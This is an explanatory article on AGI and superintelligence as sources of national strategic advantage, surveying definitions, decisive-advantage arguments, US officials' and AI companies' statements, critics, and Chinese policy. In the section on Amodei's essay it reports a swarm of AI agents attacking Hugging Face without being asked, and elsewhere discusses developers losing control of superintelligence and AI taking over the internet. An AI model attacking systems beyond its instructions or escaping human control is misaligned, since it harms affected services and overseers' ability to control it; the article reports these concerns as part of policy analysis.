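# AGI and superintelligence as strategic stakes: the case for a decisive advantage and the case against it

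## What AGI, superintelligence and a decisive advantage mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work that people do. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built a superintelligence. People disagree about whether AGI exists, both because they define it differently and because they assess current systems differently.

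Since about 2024, some AI company leaders, researchers and government advisers have written about AGI and superintelligence as strategic prizes. They argue that the first state or state-backed company to build either could gain a lead in weapons or wealth that rivals would never close. Critics dispute nearly every step of this argument.

### Definitions of AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in 1997, in an article on automated arms production and technological risk, but almost nobody noticed. A few years later Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, proposed it anew as a book title, according to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues compared nine AGI definitions and case studies in 2023.

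The most familiar definition of AGI is economic. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. The tests cover ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth a tenth of the total score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them.

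The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, used a much more demanding definition of AGI. In November 2024 it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which it defined as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task" (The Washington Times, 2024). That is close to what most writers mean by superintelligence.

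A system could meet one of these definitions and miss another. It might do most paid office work and still fail the memory tests. It might also pass every test that Hendrycks and colleagues set but lack the specialist knowledge that employers pay for, and they note that their score does not directly predict automation. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts existing definitions into four families and finds none of them workable on its own. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and rejects human ability as the standard, because human cognition is not general either.

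The question of what counts as AGI took on some practical importance on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might later date the creation of AGI to about then, and perhaps to that model. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took the answer as an admission that the term had become marketing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles, did not accept Astra's results as proof of AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that Astra scored 99.9% with software that OpenAI's rivals cannot use and 62.7% on the neutral setup, and that closed puzzles leave out most of the complexity of the real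 world. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks that AGI arrived years ago, with the first large language models. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, contrasts that view with those of researchers who think today's systems still fall short.

So "first to AGI" could refer to something that happened in the early 2020s, happened last month, or has not happened yet. If Brockman is right, a company has already reached AGI, and any decisive advantage must come from going beyond it.

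Some confusion comes from treating generality and skill as one scale. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models, Musser notes, were general but not very good. For questions of national power, skill may matter more than generality. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) bases its analysis of an AI race on superintelligence because it offers the clearest case for a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman thought a state might gain from AGI by spreading it through its economy, whether or not that state had led in developing it.

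### How the idea reached national security

The idea of a runaway machine is decades older than the term AGI. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked as a statistician with Alan Turing's wartime code-breakers, described one in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), a paper that later writers usually date to 1965. He imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The quotation in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* omits that condition.

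Good also wrote that human survival depends on building the machine early, a claim about humanity as a whole rather than about one country getting ahead of another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added the competitive part in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter that Katja Grace (2014) summarised for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7*. Bostrom asked whether a single AI project could end up dictating the future. He thought it could if it gained a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), meaning a large enough lead in technology and other means to achieve "complete world domination". The project might then form a "singleton", his word for a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major coordination problems.

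World domination is very hard to achieve and takes more than the power to destroy. A state with a big nuclear arsenal can wreck the world and still not be able to run it. What it takes also changes over time. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry on the EA Forum, points out that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

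Whether a project gains a decisive advantage depends on its lead and on the speed of takeoff. A lead is the time a rival needs to reach the same capability. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. It is fast if it takes months or less and slow if it takes years or decades. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. A lead of a given length gives a larger advantage when the technology is improving faster. As an illustration, suppose the leader is six months ahead. If some measure of capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. A follower can therefore be well into its own takeoff and still be too far behind to catch up when the leader reaches superintelligence.

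Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even a gradual takeoff could lead to DSA, and sketched how one project might get between about four months and three years ahead of everyone else.

Alongside the summary, Grace published a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who pointed out that new technologies usually spread. A small group with a better technique still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, and it normally earns more by selling the technique than by keeping it to itself. Christiano estimated that for a team with a billion-dollar budget to outcompete everybody else, AI would have to raise its productivity roughly 10,000-fold, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. A superpower would need a much smaller increase because it starts with a large share of the world economy.

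That switch from a project to a state was the main change in the idea when it entered national security writing. Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, dates the change to 2024 and gives most of the credit to two essays. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a "decisive economic and military advantage" in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, urged a coalition of democracies to seek "robust military superiority". The commission's Manhattan Project proposal came next and immediately drew the attention of AI policy researchers, according to Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*. In 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) described a "dominance doctrine" that already had its own literature.

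Writers now use several related terms. A decisive military advantage is the ability to defeat any rival, including a nuclear-armed one, with losses the leader would accept. The research organisation RAND uses "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead that grows through economic feedback until the follower cannot restore the balance. Mateusz treats the racing advocates' phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage". The meanings are close, but a state might be able to win any war with acceptable losses and still be unable to govern the world afterwards.

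### The argument in six premises

Amadori and colleagues reconstructed the dominance doctrine from its proponents' own statements. With an assumption about timing at the front and a recommendation at the end, it comes to this:

1. AGI may come soon enough that governments should plan for it.
2. It would speed up further AI progress or economic growth.
3. The first developer's lead would outlast its rivals' efforts to catch up.
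4. The developer, or the state behind it, could turn that lead into military or economic dominance.
5. The developer would keep control of the system.
6. So a state should try to be first.

The last line is a conclusion, but people who accept everything above it still dispute it, so it needs testing like the rest.

Critics reject different parts of the argument. Adherents of what Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over a great deal of human work without producing any weapon that lets one actor prevail over all others. They reject premise 4, and many also expect slower progress. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" largely agree with the dominance camp about how fast and how far AI will advance, but they think it makes no difference who wins, because the winner would not control what it had built. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, from the website of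 the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this case.

The premises are also connected, and support for one can weaken another. Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for a decisive military advantage. ASI would have to bring an extremely rapid jump in military capability, since gradual improvement would let other states keep up or intervene to stop the project. ASI would also have to remove a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. But in theory, a very rapid jump is also when developers are most likely to lose control of ASI. Greater confidence in a fast takeoff should therefore make dominance seem more plausible and control less plausible.

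Mateusz breaks the recommendation into claims that advocates seldom argue for separately: that an AI conferring a decisive strategic advantage is possible in principle, that it would be good for the United States to have it, and that the United States could build it soon enough to justify the expense. Even if all three are true, trying to build it might not be the best policy once China and others have reacted.

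### Three claims that people run together

Much of the public argument slides between claims of very different strength:

- AI matters to national power.
- Being first to AGI brings a large gain.
- Being first brings a permanent and decisive gain.

Few people deny that AI matters to national power. A government can accept this and conclude only that its firms, ministries and armed forces should adopt AI widely, including AI that others invented. According to Katzke and Futerman, the dominant view in American politics at the end of 2024 was that the country should keep a general technological edge over China. They argue that this need not involve a race to superintelligence. Grace observed that AI systems could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different parties would control different copies.

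A first-mover advantage is a large gain from being first. It might be profits, a stronger negotiating position, or even eventual victory in a war with heavy losses. It may also fade as others catch up.

Having a decisive advantage is different from achieving a decisive gain. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but failed to get the political outcome it wanted. He also cites North Sentinel Island, whose few inhabitants have driven off visitors with Stone Age weapons. The island is weaker evidence than the wars that superior power does not guarantee control, because outsiders have little to gain there and have not tried very hard, as he more or less concedes. Someone who believes in a decisive strategic advantage would reply that superintelligence would change what a stronger state can easily do, but that is the claim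 in dispute.

How much risk a government should run to be first depends on whether the advantage would last. If it fades, coming second is a serious setback, but a country can recover. If it is permanent, the loss is too, and crash programmes or attacks on a rival's data centres start to look reasonable. Evidence that AI improves targeting shows that AI matters to national power, and evidence that a company earned more because it released its model first shows a first-mover advantage, but neither shows that the advantage is permanent.

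### What could count as evidence

Nobody can directly test the claim that superintelligence would give a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), because nobody has built a superintelligence and no state has ever dominated the whole world by other means. Speeches and official documents show what leaders believe, or want others to believe, but are poor evidence that they are right. Strategic reasoning and game theory can show what states would do given certain aims and payoffs, but the analyst has to supply those. Economic models similarly depend on the analyst's assumptions about growth and feedback. Measurements of AI progress cover existing systems, and somebody has to extrapolate from them to systems that do not exist. History offers real outcomes, but a proponent can always answer that the precedents do not apply, because, as Christiano argued in his dissent, a case for DSA has to be a case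 that AI is an unusual technology. The separate premises are easier to study than the whole claim. For example, researchers can already estimate how many months one developer trails another, and how much AI speeds up the work of the people building it.

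## What American officials and AI companies say is at stake

American officials and company leaders have talked about an AI race with China since about 2017, often without mentioning AGI. They often claim only that AI matters to national power. Some claim that whoever reaches AGI first will gain a large advantage, and a few claim that the advantage will be permanent. Speakers use the same words, especially "winning" and "dominance", for all three claims, so it takes some care to tell which one they are making.

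### Calls for a national AGI programme

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. A crash programme is only worth the money if having AGI early brings a large gain, so the commission was implicitly claiming that it would, though not necessarily that the gain would be permanent. The original Manhattan Project gave the United States a nuclear monopoly that lasted four years.

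About two months later, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, made a larger promise, that the United States could "secure dominance for the next century" if it followed SCSP's recommendations. Its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* called for several AGI "moonshots" to run in parallel, an AGI computing cluster on a military base near Washington with a general in charge, and a national bank to finance infrastructure. It also called for the National Security Council to prepare options for destroying or disrupting AGI systems that other countries had turned against the United States.

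A century of dominance would be close to a permanent and decisive gain, but little else in the memo supports the idea that AGI would bring one. SCSP described AGI as the next general-purpose technology after electrification and digitisation, arriving in levels, with the next due in 2025. The United States also led in electrification, but that didn't stop its rivals from getting electricity. SCSP's evidence mostly compared the current state of the two countries' AI industries, which helps to show who was ahead but not why the lead would last. For example, private AI investment in the United States in 2023 was almost nine times China's.

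*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to organise and protect such a project, describes an "unmatched strategic advantage" for whoever builds and controls superintelligence. It also warns that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. If that is right, China might get a copy of the winning system soon after the Americans build it.

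Trump's November 2025 order on the Genesis Mission compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition". The mission brings the Energy Department's laboratories, universities and AI companies together to build a shared platform for scientific research. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here* celebrated the mission as a drive for superintelligence, but the passage it quotes is about scientific discovery, economic growth and "global technology dominance".

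### Winning without AGI

In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". As Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. According to the plan, whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. On that account, the country with the largest ecosystem wins even if it isn't first, and it could win with AI that falls far short of AGI.

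Some of Trump's advisers did not expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had "effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. Both men wanted to win an AI race but did not think it was a race to AGI. Someone who expects AGI soon has a reason to keep advanced chips out of China, while someone who measures victory by market share has a reason to sell them there.

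Military statements are mostly about speed. The Defense Department's January 2026 AI strategy, as quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), accepts "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its makers intended. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth could judge the risks this way for targeting and planning software without believing in AGI.

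Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate's Democrats, warned that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind "everywhere", from the economy to education. His claim is about how many things AI affects, and a country that has fallen behind in all of them may still catch up. Axios' *Trump's America-First AI risk* (2025) went further, saying that American economic and military dominance would "evaporate" if China gained "a decisive advantage in AI". This is true almost by definition, but it is harder to show that a country could gain such an advantage.

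### Trump's "Super Intelligence"

Trump made his strongest statement about the stakes on a visit to Ireland in September 2026. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He posted the phrase again in capitals on 14 September. Taken literally, it means that winning AI would bring a decisive advantage, but Trump did not explain what winning would involve or how anyone would know that it had happened.

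Two weeks later, in an executive order of 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), Trump instructed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they would have written "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order's definition, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes, covers exactly what American law already called artificial intelligence, namely machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. That would include a program that recommends films, so the order's term is unrelated to superintelligence as Bostrom and others use the word. The meaning may change, because his science adviser has to propose a new legal definition.

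For now, American officials who mention super intelligence usually just mean AI. The "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced in October coordinates federal work on AI in general. RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that in November he said states could get rich "by having them", apparently meaning data centres. Sputnik's *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026) reported that he wrote on 28 November that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory.

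The new name seems to be mainly an attempt to improve the technology's image. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* gives this explanation and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI and 73% would oppose a data centre in their own community. Trump came closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence at a rally in Arizona on 14 October. 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI* quotes him as saying that superintelligence can sometimes become "too 'super'" and that people need to watch it. This worry is about controlling the technology and doesn't involve a rival country.

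On the day of the renaming order, Trump and the heads of the largest technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The companies agreed to monitor their models, accept independent audits and set up board committees. Despite the accord's title, these terms would suit any risky industry and do not depend on a view about what the first country to reach AGI would gain.

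### Amodei's essay and the limit on slowing down

Trump was answering Dario Amodei, who on 12 September had called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

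He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Then democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead Chinese projects. If Chinese projects took the lead, he argues, they would endanger the whole world by taking the safety risks that American companies were trying to avoid. If those risks did not lead to disaster, the projects could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the passage. Amodei is describing a decisive advantage, but he attributes it to a lead in AI, not to AGI in particular.

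In an earlier essay, he had also described an "existential imperative" to stop the Chinese Communist Party from taking the lead, and Current Affairs attacked him for it. His colleague Tarun Chhabra told the Senate in December 2025 that the party wanted "run-the-table dominance" of critical technologies. Chhabra (2025) was describing what China's leaders want, which doesn't show that AI could provide it.

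Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington tightens its chip controls and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Washington does nothing and Chinese companies quickly catch up. The stakes are high in both, but a lead that Washington must keep defending with chip controls does not yet sustain itself.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the essay on the day it appeared. According to WYSO, he said he would delay selling OpenAI shares to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. He was less worried than Amodei about giving ground to China. Mediafax's *Trump declară război alarmismului legat de AI* reports his view that the pressure to beat China cannot justify excessive risks. According to *Chiny wbrew trendowi*, from the Polish broadcaster TVN24, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the essay in general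 terms without addressing its demands about China.

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Altman named two dangers, a loss of control over AI and too much power in the hands of one person or company. The second suggests that he, too, thinks AI could give its owner something like a decisive advantage, and the owner he had in mind could just as well be American.

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, objects that Amodei asserts that a Chinese lead is dangerous without showing how that lead would become domination. He agrees that democracies need AI good enough to defend themselves, but argues that a country can lead in one kind of AI and trail in another, and that a better model does not mine minerals, build factories or move drones to a battlefield. A specific gap would matter, such as a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways American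 systems could not detect, block or recover from. Amodei would have to say how large the gap must be and how long it would last.

In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Amodei compared powerful AI to a new country of 10 million people, all of Nobel Prize standard in every field. They would speed up science and the economy, analyse intelligence and control swarms of drones. This helps explain why AI would add to every kind of national power, but it is little help in judging relative power. If the United States had 10 million such geniuses and China had eight million at the same time, the United States would have an edge, but it is not obvious that it would dominate.

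Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming elsewhere that it will obey Beijing. That seems unfair, because Amodei treats these as alternatives, with the Chinese projects either losing control of AI or keeping it and becoming a military threat. The stronger complaint is that Amodei leaves out the steps between a lead and domination.

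### What security leaders told OpenAI

American officials and AI companies express little doubt in speeches, but apparently more in private. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI published in February, draws on interviews with 18 people. They included H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser; Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy; Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre; the head of RAND; and senior staff at the nuclear weapons laboratories. One interviewee worked for SCSP and another was OpenAI's chief economist.

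None of the interviewees was confident that they could predict the future or knew the best course. Shanahan described officials torn between people who say AI will end the human race and people who say it cannot add four-digit numbers. Several interviewees thought that adoption of AI would matter most. Danzig compared the armed forces to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut, because they struggle to use the technology available to them.

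Pat Fitch of the Los Alamos laboratory came closest to claiming that being first would bring a decisive advantage. He said the important thing was to "get there first", and that whoever quietly put fusion power on the grid or developed a $500 electric car could "own the economy of the world". That advantage would still depend on turning AI into products. Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of technology at MIT, instead expected discoveries to appear in new places all over the world and upset the balance of power.

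Pruet and colleagues treat decisive advantage as an open possibility. To show what it might look like, they suppose that AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have advanced as far as it otherwise would in a century, and submarines designed to stay hidden for decades might no longer be hard to find. They offer this only as an illustration, and say the uncertainties are too large for quantitative estimates of how AI will change the timing of such advances.

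They then contrast two ways AI might improve. If capabilities rise gradually as a country spends more on computing, a state that is behind loses more by attacking its rival's AI programme than by waiting. If capabilities jump, so that a small lead suddenly becomes decisive, that state has a stronger reason to strike first. The middle case is what they call "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary at a few things, such as hacking, and ordinary at the rest. They also want to know whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI computing power would make discoveries decisively faster, which nobody has measured.

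The interviewees in OpenAI's study all come from the American security establishment or from American research and business. Pruet and colleagues do not list their questions or report how many people held each view. OpenAI staff chose the quotations and reviewed the manuscript. The paper concludes that governments need more technical help from AI laboratories. This conclusion serves OpenAI's interests, since it would like to provide that help. But a company that only wanted to promote the race would be unlikely to publish so much doubt about it. The paper is useful evidence that experienced officials disagree and know that they are guessing, but it cannot show how common any one view is.

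### Why leaders talk this way

Leaders may say these things because they believe them, want money or fewer rules, or want to impress a rival. Several of these reasons can apply to a single speech.

Joe Biden's administration restricted exports of advanced chips, which shut American companies out of part of a very large market. Transformer traces the restrictions partly to a fear of AGI, which grew after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The administration's willingness to accept that loss is the best evidence that the fear was sincere. The idea of a sudden takeoff that would give the winner lasting dominance then became popular among policymakers. People's positions on chips also tend to follow their beliefs about superintelligence. When Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in December 2025, Brookings observed that the critics' case depended on superintelligence being close.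 UnHerd divided security hawks into those who want to speed America up and those who want to hold China back, and found that officials more worried about losing control of AI leaned towards holding China back.

Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. According to Chhabra, it refuses to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world, so it must lose some business. But the chip controls it campaigns for also hold back its Chinese competitors. Sacks responded to Amodei's call to slow down by saying that AI companies were free to do so whenever they liked, and that they had a selfish reason to, since they could face huge liability if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions that Amodei's essay could be read as marketing ahead of a share sale, but he chooses to take Amodei at his word.

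The evidence on money and regulation comes mainly from a Transformer article, which presents research for a forthcoming paper by four people, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. The four traced how technology companies invoked the race with China and what the companies asked for when they did.

For years, some of the people making these warnings have also stood to gain financially. According to Transformer, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions in public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a Defense Department deal worth $249 million in 2022. Palantir,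 a software company whose chief executive talks in similar terms, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay had called for a trillion-dollar build-out, started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

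The link with regulation is more direct, because companies have made the argument openly:

- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind China.
- In 2024 a website that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill on safety testing, would let China take the lead.
- In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, and used the race to argue for looser copyright rules on training data, among other things.
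- A political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China towards "global AI superiority".

Politicians make the same argument. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025) reported that Trump used it in November 2025 against separate state rules. After Amodei's essay, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that America would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate. None of these arguments depends on AGI being possible, because they can rest on the fear of falling behind in an important industry.

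This research shows convincingly that companies used the race to get things they wanted, but is less convincing on why they believed in it or whether it changed any decision. Palantir might have won its contracts without mentioning China. Anthropic cites the race to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. If the same premise can support either policy, something else must determine which one a company supports, and commercial interest is an obvious candidate. Transformer discloses that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), paid for some of the think tanks that shaped Biden's approach.

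There is much less evidence that leaders talk about a race in order to influence Beijing. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, does want to tell China that America will outcompete it and deter aggression but is willing to negotiate. People in China take such talk as a signal whether or not it is meant as one. Transformer reports that a participant at a conference in Shanghai said the first line of the Action Plan had made life harder for Chinese advocates of safety rules. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, thinks it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei called it a "grave danger".

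People with a financial interest in a claim can still be right, but their word alone is weak evidence. When Wang said in a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration that America must win the "AI war", his reasons needed checking like anyone else's. Transformer acknowledges that some promoters of the race are true believers with legitimate concerns. Executives' word also counts for a little more when they argue for something that would cost them money, as Altman did when he put off his share sale.

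### A race with no finish line

Some critics accept that the United States and China are competing but deny that either can win in the way a runner wins a race. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense and one of OpenAI's interviewees, wrote the best-known version of this with Jim Mitre. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races:

1. to innovate, which includes the race to AGI;
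2. to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies;
3. to spread it through the economy;
4. to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres and standards;
5. to the bottom, where both sides cut corners on safety and which both should try not to run.

In their view, the United States has a narrow lead in building the most capable models but is weaker in military adoption, robotics and supplying AI to other countries. Pentagon procurement is slow, and China installs more industrial robots than any other country and offers poorer countries cheap systems that are good enough. Since the best Chinese models trail by only months, being first "may not prove decisive". In *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, Kahl disputes the Action Plan's picture of a single finish line and a single victor, and argues that neither country can achieve true dominance.

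Law professors Arbel and Tokson add that a leader that moves faster may also speed up its rivals by giving them more to copy. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept the method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind. OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, so its competitors knew where to put their effort. Rivals can also train their models on a leader's outputs, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic has documented distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies that involved more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

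They admit that some leads last. Countries have led for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because these depend on factories, capital and manufacturing know-how that outsiders cannot easily copy. AI also depends on chips and power stations, so it is unclear how far it belongs with these exceptions.

Arbel and Tokson conclude that a country could win an AI race permanently only by using a temporary advantage to disable its rival. It would have to conquer the other country, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it so severely that it submitted for good. If policymakers have this in mind, they should say so in public.

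A believer in decisive strategic advantage could accept nearly all of that and answer that such an advantage is the finish line, because it would let one state stop all the others from competing, perhaps without a war. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could neutralise a nuclear arsenal. But they allow that the advantages of superintelligence are "potentially enormous", and their main reply is that building it before anyone knows how to control it would be reckless. The objection therefore works well against the Action Plan's race for the largest ecosystem, but it is not enough against a race to superintelligence without the argument about control.

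They treat self-improving AI a little too hastily. They think rivals would soon catch up unless the improvement were exponential, but exponential growth alone does not widen the relative gap between two competitors. If each side's AI doubles in capability every year and one is a year behind, the follower stays at half the leader's level. It falls further behind in relative terms only if the leader's growth rate keeps rising.

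In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk from May 2025, Beall (2025) distinguished a contest with China for economic and military supremacy, which strategists understand, from a race towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". A country could come first in the race towards superintelligence and lose everything, because it would not control what it had built. Beall wants the United States to dominate the contest with China without causing a disaster in the superintelligence race. He says the AGI race cannot be won, "only survived", and that Washington should seek a treaty with Beijing.

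Beall fears that governments will believe superintelligence offers a decisive gain and go to war to stop a rival from building it first. He does not dismiss that belief himself. His distinction between the contest among countries and the race to build AGI or superintelligence fits much of the American record. Sacks and Schumer were talking about the contest among countries, the commission wanted AGI itself, and Amodei is trying to slow the race to build it without losing the contest. The distinction is harder to apply in practice. Beall calls for rapid military adoption of AI and for exporting American systems to allies, and the companies that would supply them include those trying to build superintelligence.

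## What China and other governments say and do

Most American arguments for racing assume that China is trying to build AGI first, though some assume less. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", so he evidently thought the Chinese Communist Party had not yet done so. He worried that China could become competitive once it tried.

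Chinese leaders, officials and companies have published a great deal about AI. Some of these texts are instructions to ministries, while others show only what an editor was willing to print. A few of the key terms are hard to translate.

### Official plans

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017. The plan carries a lot of authority because the State Council sets targets for ministries and provinces. Under the plan, China was to keep up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's "primary" AI innovation centre by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The 2030 target is about research and industry, and a country could meet it without building AGI. Americans often quote it as proof that China wants to dominate AI, but the Chinese word translated as "primary", *zhuyao*,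 can also mean "major".

In April 2023 the Politburo, the two dozen or so top leaders of the Chinese Communist Party, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the standard Chinese term for AGI, but it literally means "general-purpose AI" and can also describe chatbots like ChatGPT, which had come out five months earlier. The Politburo may have been endorsing the pursuit of human-level AI or just telling officials to take chatbots seriously.

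Policy since then has concentrated on getting people to use AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025 set targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 for the spread of AI devices, agents and applications through the economy, according to *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026), a column in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 also calls for more AI Plus.

In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?"), published in the magazine Hongqi Wengao in 2026, Yang Jianlei calls AI a tool of production, neither "digital life" nor all-powerful, and warns that people who misunderstand this could make strategic mistakes. He thinks competition is shifting from the size of models to their practical use, which suits China because it has plenty of electricity, factories of every kind and huge amounts of data. He hopes that China's shortage of chips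 will push it to stop copying the Western habit of piling up computing power. But he complains that most of the central ideas in AI came from the West, and he wants China to lead instead of follow. The magazine's editors presented his article as one of three scholars' views for readers to consider, so it is not a statement of policy.

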